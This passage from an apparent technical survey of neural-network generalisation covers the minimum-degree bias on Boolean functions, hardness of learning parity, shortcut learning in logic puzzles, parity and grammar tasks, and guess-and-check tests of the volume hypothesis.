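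The proofs apply to the extracted controllers and carry over to the networks only if a network's memory never leaves the groups found during extraction or, in the softmax version, never drifts too far from a single state. The evidence that this condition holds comes from samples and is uneven. The extracted controller for the universal machine stopped changing after 23 of 100 runs, but the one for decimal multiplication was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs.

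### Why traces helped in one study and not the other

The graph networks of Saldyt and Kambhampati had to predict the algorithm's trace of intermediate values and, separately, the final parents, and they could compute the parents by a different method. On the grid, the controller's actions carry out the computation, and the sum is whatever the grid contains when the controller stops. A controller that matches every action therefore can't reach the answer in a different way.

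The grid also stores intermediate results exactly. The controller chooses one symbol to write, and small errors in its scores don't change what it writes as long as the right symbol scores highest. The graph networks had to keep their results as lists of continuous numbers and feed their own imperfect predictions into the next step, so errors could build up.

The controller's task at each step also stays the same size as the input grows. When adding in binary, it reads one of four symbols, and the correct action depends on which of a handful of states it is in, so short sums can cover nearly every situation that arises in long ones. In a larger graph, by contrast, a node may have many more neighbours than any node in training, and attention has to pick out the right one.

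Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task, so it is hard to say how much each of these differences matters. The closest is an experiment by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Their network has no external grid, but it learned depth-first search perfectly from traces when its states were discrete and failed when they were not, so exact intermediate states are the best-supported explanation. In both successful studies, though, the traces came from running an algorithm that was already known.

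## Boolean functions with missing inputs

In most of the earlier cases, researchers used a network's mistakes to work out what it had learned. For functions of bits, they can often predict the mistakes before training. They leave some inputs out of the training set, calculate the lowest-degree function that fits the others, and check whether the network learns that function.

### Functions as sums of products

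Let every input bit be +1 or −1. There is exactly one way to write any function of such bits as a sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Such a sum always exists because, for each input, there is a polynomial that equals 1 on that input and 0 on all the others. For two bits, ¼(1 + x₁)(1 − x₂) is the polynomial for the input (+1, −1). Multiplying each polynomial by the function's value on its input and adding the results gives the function, and expanding the brackets turns it into a sum of products.

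A function's degree is the number of inputs in its longest product, so majority of three bits has degree 3 and parity of n bits has degree n.

### The smallest example

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained on all the inputs in one part of the input space and tested on the rest. The training set includes every input in that part, so a shortage of training examples can't explain a network's errors on the withheld inputs. Its answers there depend on its implicit bias.

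Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and training includes only inputs with x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁x₂ | Rule "x₁" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

The rule "x₁" fits the training data perfectly and has degree 1 instead of 2, but it is wrong on every withheld input. The mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂ also fits the training data perfectly for any number α, which Abbe and colleagues call the leak. On the withheld inputs the mixture equals (1 − 2α)x₁, while the right answer is −x₁, so its sign is wrong whenever α is below ½.

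In a second version, training leaves out only the inputs where both bits are −1. On the remaining inputs, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always 0, so x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. This degree-1 function outputs −3 on the withheld inputs, where the right answer is 1.

When several functions share the lowest degree, the minimum-degree solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree. Ties are broken by the same sum at the next degree down, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function.

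### What is proved and what is observed

Abbe and colleagues proved that training finds the minimum-degree solution in random features models. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training changes only the output weights. The result holds for targets that depend on a limited number of bits, in the limit of many hidden units and many input bits.

Gradient descent from zero uses the shortest products of inputs available because it finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm, and longer products need larger output weights. In a hidden unit with random weights and d inputs, a product of k inputs has a typical squared coefficient of about 1/d^k, so building that product out of such units takes output weights with a squared norm of about d^k. With 100 inputs, x₁x₂ requires roughly 100 times the squared norm of x₁. This argument depends on the activation function (the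 nonlinear step in each hidden unit). If the units square their input, single bits have no advantage over pairs.

The other proofs cover two kinds of linear networks that start from small weights, and they apply only to linear targets with one frozen bit. These cases are narrow because the lower-degree alternative to the frozen bit is then a constant.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers ten times on each of three functions of 15 bits, and for all three functions the networks learned solutions very close to the minimum-degree one. One target was the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits in a ring, and training left out the inputs whose first three bits were all −1. The network replaced the product of those three bits with terms containing fewer bits.

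*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on the same kinds of task. When the target was x₁x₂ and the pair (−1, −1) was withheld from training, all five runs were 100% accurate on the training inputs and 0% on the withheld ones.

Another test used the majority vote of three bits, leaving out the inputs where the first two were both −1. The minimum-degree solution gets half of the withheld inputs right. The transformers averaged 60.1% on them, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points, which is almost exactly what four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give. One run in five probably found the right rule, so the bias toward the minimum-degree solution is strong but doesn't determine every outcome.

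### Leaks and exceptions

Some networks learn a mixture of the target and the minimum-degree solution. Abbe and colleagues found this in a plain network with four hidden layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In the MLP, larger training steps increased the leak α, which is the target's weight in the mixture, but it stayed below ½. When the pair (−1, −1) is withheld, the mixture outputs 4α − 3 on it, so a leak below ½ gives an output below −1, while the correct value is 1.

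Architecture also affects the leak. Abbe and colleagues removed the transformer's position encoding and let each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The leak then depended on where the relevant bits were. When the target was a function of the first two of 16 bits, freezing the first gave a leak of 0.55 and freezing the second gave −0.02. Restoring the position encoding reduced the larger leak to 0.17.

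The bias toward low-degree solutions can also disappear when every input is relevant. A transformer trained on the parity of four bits, with one frozen, almost recovered the true function when those bits were its only inputs. Adding a few irrelevant bits restored the low-degree solution. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the RASP-L conjecture, found a similar exception for the AND of all the input bits, and suggest that the network learns the shortest RASP-L program in that case.

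Inputs with more than two values make a bigger difference. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1. In every training example x₁ or x₂ was 1, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 again fits. With a moderate step size, the transformer instead ended very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − x₁² − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

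which has degree 4. As a polynomial this looks complicated, but on these inputs it is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂. It is right on only one of the four withheld pairs, (0, 0). So for such inputs, low degree doesn't predict the network's mistakes, and a short description in words might do better.

### Building in the right structure

A bias towards low degree can be useful. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers data in which many observed bits depend on a few hidden ones. It proves that every task on such data has a solution whose degree is at most the number of hidden bits.

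Researchers can counter the bias when it is unwanted, but they must know in advance which inputs belong together, as with the index hints for addition. Ma and colleagues added an adjustable term to the attention scores and initialised it to favour the interactions that the task requires. All five runs then got the withheld inputs of x₁x₂ right. A random term with the same number of parameters left accuracy at 0%. Accuracy was also 0% when they started the ordinary attention weights in the desired pattern, because training erased it.

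Abbe and colleagues tried a less specific aid on their ring of 15 bits by penalizing any change in the output when the input bits are reordered. The error on withheld inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95. It probably couldn't reach zero because the target is unchanged only when the whole ring rotates, so the method also penalizes the correct function.

### Parity with more −1s than in training

The same reasoning explains one kind of failure on longer parity problems. Abbe and colleagues keep the number of bits fixed and treat the number of −1s as the length, since a +1 never changes a product. The parity of a string with s −1s is

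(−1)^s = (1 − 2)^s = 1 − 2s + 2s(s − 1) − …

where the next term contains s(s − 1)(s − 2), and so on. If no training string has more than r −1s, every term after the one with r such factors is zero throughout training. Cutting the sum off there gives a function of degree at most r that fits all the training data. For r = 2, the result is

| Number of −1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
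| Parity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Minimum-degree solution | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

Abbe and colleagues proved that for the parity of k bits, this solution has a mean squared error larger than the square of "k − 1 choose r". For k = 15 and r = 2, the error is larger than 91², or 8,281, whereas always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

The solution also gives the same sign to every string with more than r entries equal to −1. It is a polynomial of degree r in s, so it can change sign at most r times, and all r changes have occurred by s = r. The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity likewise gave one answer to all strings with slightly more than 20 ones. A lookup table of counts predicts much the same behavior, so this result doesn't show which account is right.

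In an experiment with an MLP and 15 bits, lowering the limit on −1s from 10 to 6 reduced the coefficient of the full product and increased those of shorter products. Both changes were in the predicted direction, though the MLP learned a mixture of products.

### The degree curriculum

Abbe and colleagues also used the bias to make parity easier to learn. Their degree curriculum first trains the network only on strings with very few −1s, then raises the limit on −1s each time the loss falls below 0.001. The minimum-degree solution contains longer products at each stage, so the network can build on the shorter ones it has already learned.

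With the curriculum, an MLP learned the parity of 30 bits from at most 20,000 random strings, whereas the same network failed without it even when given 100,000. The early stages can't have contributed much, because only about three in 20,000 random 30-bit strings have five or fewer −1s. A version that generates its own strings could supply more of them for those stages.

Strings with few −1s help partly because their bits no longer average to zero. If each bit has an average of m, one can write it as m + z, where z averages to zero. Then

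x₁x₂ = m² + mz₁ + mz₂ + z₁z₂,

and the single terms z₁ and z₂ show which bits matter. When m is zero, those terms vanish.

*Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) reports a similar effect without a curriculum. The target function was x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, with 50 input bits. When all bits averaged zero, a network quickly learned the first term and then stalled. Giving each bit a small random average sped up learning, and larger averages helped more.

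### Boolean influence

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) had earlier turned the bias into a numerical prediction. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues froze one bit at 1 during training and compared the error with that bit's Boolean influence. For a function with values ±1, a bit's influence is the share of inputs on which flipping the bit changes the function's value. It also equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all products containing the bit.

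The target has the form g + xₖh, where xₖ is the frozen bit and neither g nor h contains it. A network that drops xₖ from every product learns g + h, which is correct when xₖ = 1 and off by 2h when xₖ = −1. Half the mean squared error over all inputs is therefore the average of h², which is the influence of xₖ.

One example is a function that equals x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. Flipping x₂ changes the output only when x₁ = 1, so the influence of x₂ is ½. If x₂ is always 1 in the training data, the predicted error is ½. A network that divided each coefficient equally between the products with and without x₂ would have an error of ¼, so the error helps distinguish the two biases.

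The main test used a function of 11 bits. The first three bits select a small window among the other eight, and the answer is the majority vote in that window. For an MLP and a transformer, the error was close to the influence of whichever bit was frozen. An MLP-Mixer, which was designed for images, had larger errors that followed the same pattern. In linear networks, the errors approached the frozen bit's influence as the networks got deeper or their starting weights got smaller.

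### Low sensitivity and low frequency

A function's average sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all its bits. Hahn and Rofin's account of parity is based on this measure. For a function with values ±1, it also equals the average number of bits in the function's products, weighted by their squared coefficients. A preference for low degree and a preference for low sensitivity therefore often lead to the same function. For example, degree and sensitivity are both 1 for x₁ and both 2 for x₁x₂.

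Degree and average sensitivity can differ widely for functions whose longest products have tiny coefficients. The AND of ten bits has degree 10, but flipping a bit almost never changes the output, so its average sensitivity is only about 0.02. A network that easily learns such a function may still have a bias towards low sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses sensitivity to explain why transformers handle noise in the input bits better than LSTMs do for several functions.

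When inputs vary continuously, networks tend to fit low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones, which is called low-frequency bias or spectral bias. For ±1 inputs, products of inputs correspond to waves, and a product's degree (the number of inputs in it) corresponds to frequency. In the frozen-bit experiments, networks similarly learn the shorter products first. Once those fit the data, adding longer ones would barely lower the loss.

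However, whether a function counts as low-frequency depends on how its inputs are represented. In modular addition, where each number is a separate symbol, low frequencies have no advantage, and Nanda and colleagues' network learned frequencies scattered across the range. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists several other measures of simplicity and expects them to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. Researchers construct functions like those in this section to make the measures disagree.

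### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently

The minimum-degree bias concerns which function a network learns when several fit the data. With some high-degree targets, gradient descent can't even fit the data in a reasonable time.

Suppose the target function is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about a single bit does no better than chance, and its accuracy doesn't indicate what to change. The gradient is an average over examples, and for most subsets this average contains almost no information about which subset is correct. Kearns proved in 1998 that any method relying on approximate averages needs exponentially many of them to learn the hardest parity.

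The data are sufficient to identify the subset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each example is a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to the subset, and that a computer can solve these equations quickly if no labels are wrong.

Kearns's result leaves open whether one particular parity is hard to learn, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can express a parity of k bits with only k + 1 hidden units. But from normally distributed starting weights, gradient descent with added noise makes almost no progress unless the number of steps is exponential in k. For nearly all weights, the gradient is so small that the noise dominates and the weights move at random.

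The proof assumes an unusual loss that multiplies the output by the right answer. It also applies only to very long parities. For a million steps and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, they must have more than about 2,000 bits. In practice, networks fail on much shorter parities, so the theorem gives a plausible mechanism for those failures but doesn't apply to them.

High degree alone doesn't make a target unlearnable, because different starting weights can remove the obstacle. In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024), Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a similar network learns the parity of all d bits in a reasonable number of steps if its hidden weights start at random values of exactly +1 or −1. The weighted sum in each hidden unit then gives the number of bits that match the signs of its weights, which determines the parity up to a fixed sign. The output layer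 only has to combine these counts. The network still learns if the starting weights are perturbed by about 1/d, but if they are normally distributed, it does no better than guessing.

Bad local minima do not explain every failure either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that they are not an obstacle to learning parity in networks arranged as a tree. A downhill path leads out of one half-learned state, but its start appears to be extremely flat, and flatter still as the number of bits grows.

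Gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits, but the number of examples it uses rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. For k relevant bits among d, about d^(k − 1) examples are enough, ignoring smaller factors. With 100 bits, that is 10,000 examples for k = 3 and ten billion for k = 6.

Paren compared transformers and MLPs on parities of a random half of the input bits. With the number of training steps fixed, MLPs improved steadily as the training set grew, but transformers could get worse. Their training accuracy also stayed low, so they were slow to fit the larger sets. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels, as expected from a stronger simplicity bias. But they had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs and used a different step size, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

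## Training data that two rules fit

In the experiments with withheld Boolean inputs, a wrong rule fitted every training example. In many other tasks, a shortcut fits most of the examples and only the intended rule fits them all. The intended rule has the lower loss in these tasks, but the network can still learn the shortcut. How often this happens depends on how many examples contradict the shortcut, the network and the random seed.

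### Logic puzzles with an exact solution

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on logic puzzles such as "Alice is smart. If smart, then evil. If smart and evil, then sad. Is Alice sad?" A puzzle has between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The answer is "true" if the rules lead from the facts to the adjective in the question, and "false" otherwise.

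An algorithm called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It finds the rules whose conditions all hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats. In the example, the first round adds "evil" and the second adds "sad". The puzzles in the study need at most six rounds.

Zhang and colleagues worked out weights with which BERT carries out one round per layer. The first layer stores each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, filling any empty place with a condition that is always true. In each later layer, attention copies the truth value of a conclusion to every condition with the same adjective. The copy is at least 0.8 for true and at most 0.2 for false. If s is the sum of a rule's three values, the layer sets the conclusion to

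10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4, which gives exactly 1, and if any is false, s is at most 2.2, which gives 0. BERT has 12 layers, which is enough for ten rounds, and with these weights it solves every puzzle correctly.

There are about 10³⁶⁰ possible puzzles, and more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules (Van den Broeck, 2023, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*). Picking uniformly from all of them would give almost only puzzles of that size, so Zhang and colleagues used two other sampling methods. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The answers-first method decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with that choice. Either method can produce any puzzle. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000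 puzzles with each method and trained one BERT on each set. The table gives the accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
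| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining doesn't depend on how someone picked the puzzles, so neither network had learned it. Training a network on both sets together didn't help much. The network did well on new puzzles of both kinds, but its accuracy on six-step puzzles was 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first method to allow more ways of proving each conclusion.

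The study reports no training that started from the constructed weights, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would have kept the correct solution.

### Cues that come with the task

The trained networks relied partly on statistical cues, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules are more often true. In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also make "true" more likely, and longer rules make it less likely because all their conditions have to hold. The strength of these cues varies with the sampling method, which explains why accuracy drops when the method changes.

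To test this, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced rules-first set, in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The BERT trained on ordinary rules-first puzzles scored 88.3% on six-step puzzles from the balanced set, compared with 95.5% on ordinary ones, so it had been using the number of rules. A BERT trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first puzzles, up from 57.3%, but this was still far below what forward chaining would score.

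The number of puzzles one has to generate grows quickly as more cues are removed at once. Suppose a share p of a group of puzzles is true, with p above one half. Balancing the group means keeping all the false puzzles and an equal number of true ones, which leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the group. Keeping the original number of puzzles therefore requires generating 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, about 91% are true, and the factor is about 5.5. If the average rule length also has to lie in a narrow range, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. If the puzzles must also have exactly 58 rules, the factor is 55.6.

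There is also no complete list of cues to remove, because some may be too complicated for anyone to think of. The data can't be balanced on every statistic that can be calculated from the puzzle, since the right answer is one of them, so someone has to decide which statistics count as cues.

Van den Broeck argues that larger transformers wouldn't solve the problem, because accuracy on the training distribution is already about 99%, which leaves little to gain from learning the real algorithm. But *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, which studies the same type of rules, finds that more layers are essential for handling unfamiliar distributions well.

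Training on the steps seems to help more. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the experiment and found the same failure, with an accuracy of 50.0% on six-step answers-first puzzles after rules-first training. It also tested SIP-BART, which learns individual proof steps and works with a symbolic proof checker, and which was almost perfect on every test set, whichever set it had trained on.

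### When the shortcut fits nine examples in ten

With logic puzzles, nobody knows exactly which mixture of cues a network uses. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, used a task with one known shortcut. The input is five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network must determine whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 2, 9, 17, 4 and 11, the sum (43) and the largest number (17) are both odd, so the shortcut gives the right answer. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 7, the sum (37) is odd but the largest number (14) is even, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

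They chose the training examples so that the shortcut was right on 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The shortcut was wrong on all 2,048 test examples. They tested the network every 100 epochs for 15,000 epochs and counted a run as successful if the network got the entire test set right at any of these checks. The table shows how many of 30 seeds succeeded.

| Network | Shortcut right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
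|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

A more reliable shortcut made success rarer for one-layer networks with one head, as one would expect, but more common for two-layer networks. The best result for two-layer networks came from the data in which only one example in ten contradicted the shortcut.

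Shortcuts did not cause the failures in the 50% column. At 50%, the largest number contains no information about the answer, and the two-layer, two-head networks gave it 8% of their attention by the end of training. The one-layer, one-head networks trained at 90% gave it 99%.

### How rare examples can dominate training

Chou and Hoang explain the benefit by what they call shortcut saturation. If the network gives the right answer a probability of p, the example's loss is −ln p, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the right answer's output score has size 1 − p. Suppose a network follows the shortcut with 99% confidence. An example that fits the shortcut then has a gradient of size 0.01, while an exception has one of size 0.99. In a batch of 100 examples with ten exceptions, the gradient sizes add up to 0.9 for the 90 ordinary examples and 9.9 for the exceptions, so the exceptions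 now dominate learning.

The network can most easily reduce the loss by becoming less confident. At 90% confidence, the loss is 0.105 on each example the shortcut gets right and 2.30 on each example it gets wrong. Each of the 90 right examples pushes the confidence up with a strength of 0.1, and each of the 10 wrong ones pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. Both totals are 9, so they cancel, and a network that can use only the shortcut gets stuck there.

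The one-layer, one-head networks trained at 90% match this calculation closely. At the end of training, the gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from ordinary examples, and the two pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Test accuracy never exceeded 3% with any seed. Chou and Hoang suggest that in a single layer the shortcut and the correct rule compete for the same weights, while a second layer lets the network learn the correct rule without first giving up the shortcut. In the two-layer networks that succeeded, accuracy on ordinary examples mostly stayed near 100% while accuracy on exceptions rose from near zero.

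Saturation explains why a few exceptions are enough to move a network off the shortcut, but it doesn't fully explain why balanced data are worse. A network still guessing on balanced data has p = 0.5 on every example, so 100 examples pull towards their right answers with a total strength of 50. In the batch with ten exceptions, the total at 90% confidence is only 18. The exceptions in that batch have more weight relative to the other examples, but the overall pull towards a fully correct rule is weaker.

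The shortcut may also help the network learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which the correct rule requires. In balanced data, whether any one number is odd is unrelated to the answer, and the gradient gives little guidance on such targets, as with parity. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the network can lower its loss by learning the distinction. Chou and Hoang measured how well the output of the attention heads separated odd from even numbers, on a scale that can reach 0.87. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the score was 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest and 0.29 when the training data was balanced.

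No intervention on the networks directly supports either explanation. A useful shortcut also can't be strictly necessary for success, since ten of the one-layer, one-head networks succeeded with balanced data. Results from a version of the task that used remainders after division by 3 are consistent with both explanations. The shortcut there was the first number's remainder, which matches the answer a third of the time by chance. At that rate, no two-layer, two-head network succeeded, but 27 of 30 did when the rate was 50%, and 28 of 30 did when it was 15%. The first number's remainder is still informative at 15%, because the other two answers are then more likely.

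Adding layers doesn't always help a network avoid a shortcut. When the shortcut was the *largest* number's remainder, 15 of the 30 one-layer, one-head networks succeeded at a match rate of 50%, while no group of two-layer networks had more than eight successes at any match rate. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal. But with numbers from 0 to 10 in the original task, all ten two-layer, two-head networks succeeded even with balanced data. The number of layers needed to avoid a shortcut therefore has to be found separately for each task.

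### Two grammar rules and one set of questions

Researchers study how networks learn grammar using a task in which two rules fit all the training questions. The network turns a statement into a question, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" The linear rule, which depends only on word order, moves the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does" or "can") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct for English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on "The dog that can bark will run." The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" and the linear rule gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" The training questions leave out all such cases, and the test consists of them.

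Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on this task with 80 seeds per setting. The six-layer networks split into two groups, as their addition and counting networks had. Most scored 100% on the test by always using the hierarchical rule, and some scored 0% by always using the linear rule. The three-layer networks formed a single group at around 70%, so most of them followed neither rule consistently. The extra layers made networks more consistent but did not make them all learn the same rule.

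The training text also contained statements that the network didn't have to turn into questions, and these influenced which rule it learned. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the important ones have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the example about the dog. Models trained without such sentences consistently used shortcuts. With intermediate proportions of them, the rule a network used varied from seed to seed and could change during training, although accuracy on familiar sentences remained stable.

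When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of statements that favour the hierarchical rule to 10%, the average test score jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But some seeds still scored 0%, and some did even when all the statements favoured the hierarchical rule.

A trained network may contain both rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found some subnetworks inside trained transformers that follow the hierarchical rule and others that follow the linear one. In another of its experiments, the training data combined 100,000 questions that both rules fit with 10,000 that only the linear rule fits, so only the linear rule fitted all the data. The full network's score on the hierarchical test levelled off at 0% after a few thousand steps.

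Earlier studies of the same kind of task came to different conclusions about which rule networks learn. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), one type of recurrent network scored anywhere from 17% to 90% on the hierarchical test, depending only on the seed. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found that transformers were even more biased toward the linear rule than recurrent networks were. Their transformers learned only to map one sentence to another, while those of Zhao and colleagues learned to predict text word by word. This difference in training objective may partly explain the opposite results.

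Splits between seeds also occur in pretrained language models. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some of the 80 copies scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format. The others learned it and scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format with every seed.

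### What a shortcut rate depends on

The share of runs that end at a shortcut depends first on how success is defined. Chou and Hoang trained 30 two-layer, two-head networks with increased weight decay on data where the shortcut was right for 90% of examples. At some point, 21 of the networks reached a perfect test score, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly the shortcut's score. The success rate is therefore 70% if a network only has to reach a perfect score once, and 20% if it has to keep the correct rule.

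The score of a network that relies on a shortcut also depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer on the test. If the shortcut is always wrong, a network that relies on it entirely scores 0%. On the logic puzzles, cues often still predict the right answer after the sampling method changes, so a network can rely on them heavily and score 57% on the hardest puzzles. A test can also fail to reveal a shortcut at all, as happened when the parity networks that seem to look up a count were tested on short strings.

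Average scores don't show how the runs are distributed. An average of 70% on the grammar test could come from networks that each get about 70% of the questions right, like the three-layer ones, or from a group in which 70% of the networks use the hierarchical rule and 30% use the linear one. In Zhao and colleagues' counting experiments, average accuracy fell as networks got wider over some range of widths. Fewer networks succeeded in that range, but the successful ones did not get worse.

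The number of seeds limits the precision of any estimated success rate. With 23 successes in 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. With no successes in 30 runs, it could still be as high as 10%.

Researchers choose how many training examples contradict the shortcut, and changing that number alone raised one network's success rate from 0% to 77%. An average success rate across different tasks would mostly reflect such choices. Success rates are more informative when they come from a single study that changes one thing at a time.

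## Random weights that fit the data

When several rules fit the training data, gradient descent may not determine which one a network learns. If most of the weights that fit the data compute the same rule, almost any method of finding such weights will lead to that rule. Guess-and-check tests this without gradient descent. It redraws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right. Any bias toward one rule in the resulting networks can come only from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

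According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise well take up much more of the space of weights that fit the training data than weights that generalise badly do. Training would then usually find weights that generalise well even if gradient descent had no bias towards them.

### Guess-and-check on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried guess-and-check on LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to tell two kinds of image apart, given 2 to 32 training examples. They drew each weight at random from between −1 and 1. The networks that guess-and-check found were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Fitting the training images did not guarantee this, since some settings of the weights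 fit them all and get 10,000 test images wrong.

The number of guesses needed limits the method to tiny training sets. A classifier that flips a coin for each image has a one in 65,536 chance of getting 16 images right, and about one in four billion for 32. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that repeatedly make small random changes to the weights. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since a local search may have its own biases.

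They mainly compared networks with a similar loss, calculated after rescaling every layer's weights to the same size. They note that SGD would do much better without this matching, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with a higher loss. This is a large concession, because if low-loss networks generalise better and are rare among random ones, SGD's tendency to find them is an implicit bias.

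Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the original result depended on the size of the starting weights. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks with each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed the same.

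Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network gets every training image right, and SGD nearly stops there. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess-and-check. LeNet uses ReLUs, which replace negative values with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged, so doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the output scores without changing which one is highest.

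Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted all the training images. Further training almost always improved their test accuracy. So in this setting, the weights that generalise best are only a small part of those that fit the data, and SGD moves towards them. The networks trained with SGD also had larger margins, as we would expect from the maximum-margin theorem.

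### Hundreds of images

More training data might change the result, since each new example rules out some weights that generalise badly. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using networks whose weights could only be −1 or +1. They used a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. In this method, a random walk flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids the accuracy combinations it has visited most. The amount of avoidance needed to even out the visits shows how common each combination is.

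The table gives the test accuracy of the paper's basic network on handwritten digits from ten classes. The second column gives the most common accuracy among weights that fit every training image.

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

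SGD's lead fell from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues also found that gradient training's lead shrank as the data grew in most of their other comparisons, which included two more architectures and a data set of clothing images. They conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential with little data and that the architecture matters more as the data grow.

Part of the narrowing is unavoidable, because a lead in percentage points has less room as accuracy approaches 100%. The mistake counts are less clear. With 30 digits, the random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many mistakes as those trained on all images at once, and with 600 digits they made 2.2 times as many. As the data grew, this ratio rose for all three architectures on digits but fell for all three on clothing. So random weights that fit the data perform well with more data, but it is less certain that the optimiser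 stops mattering.

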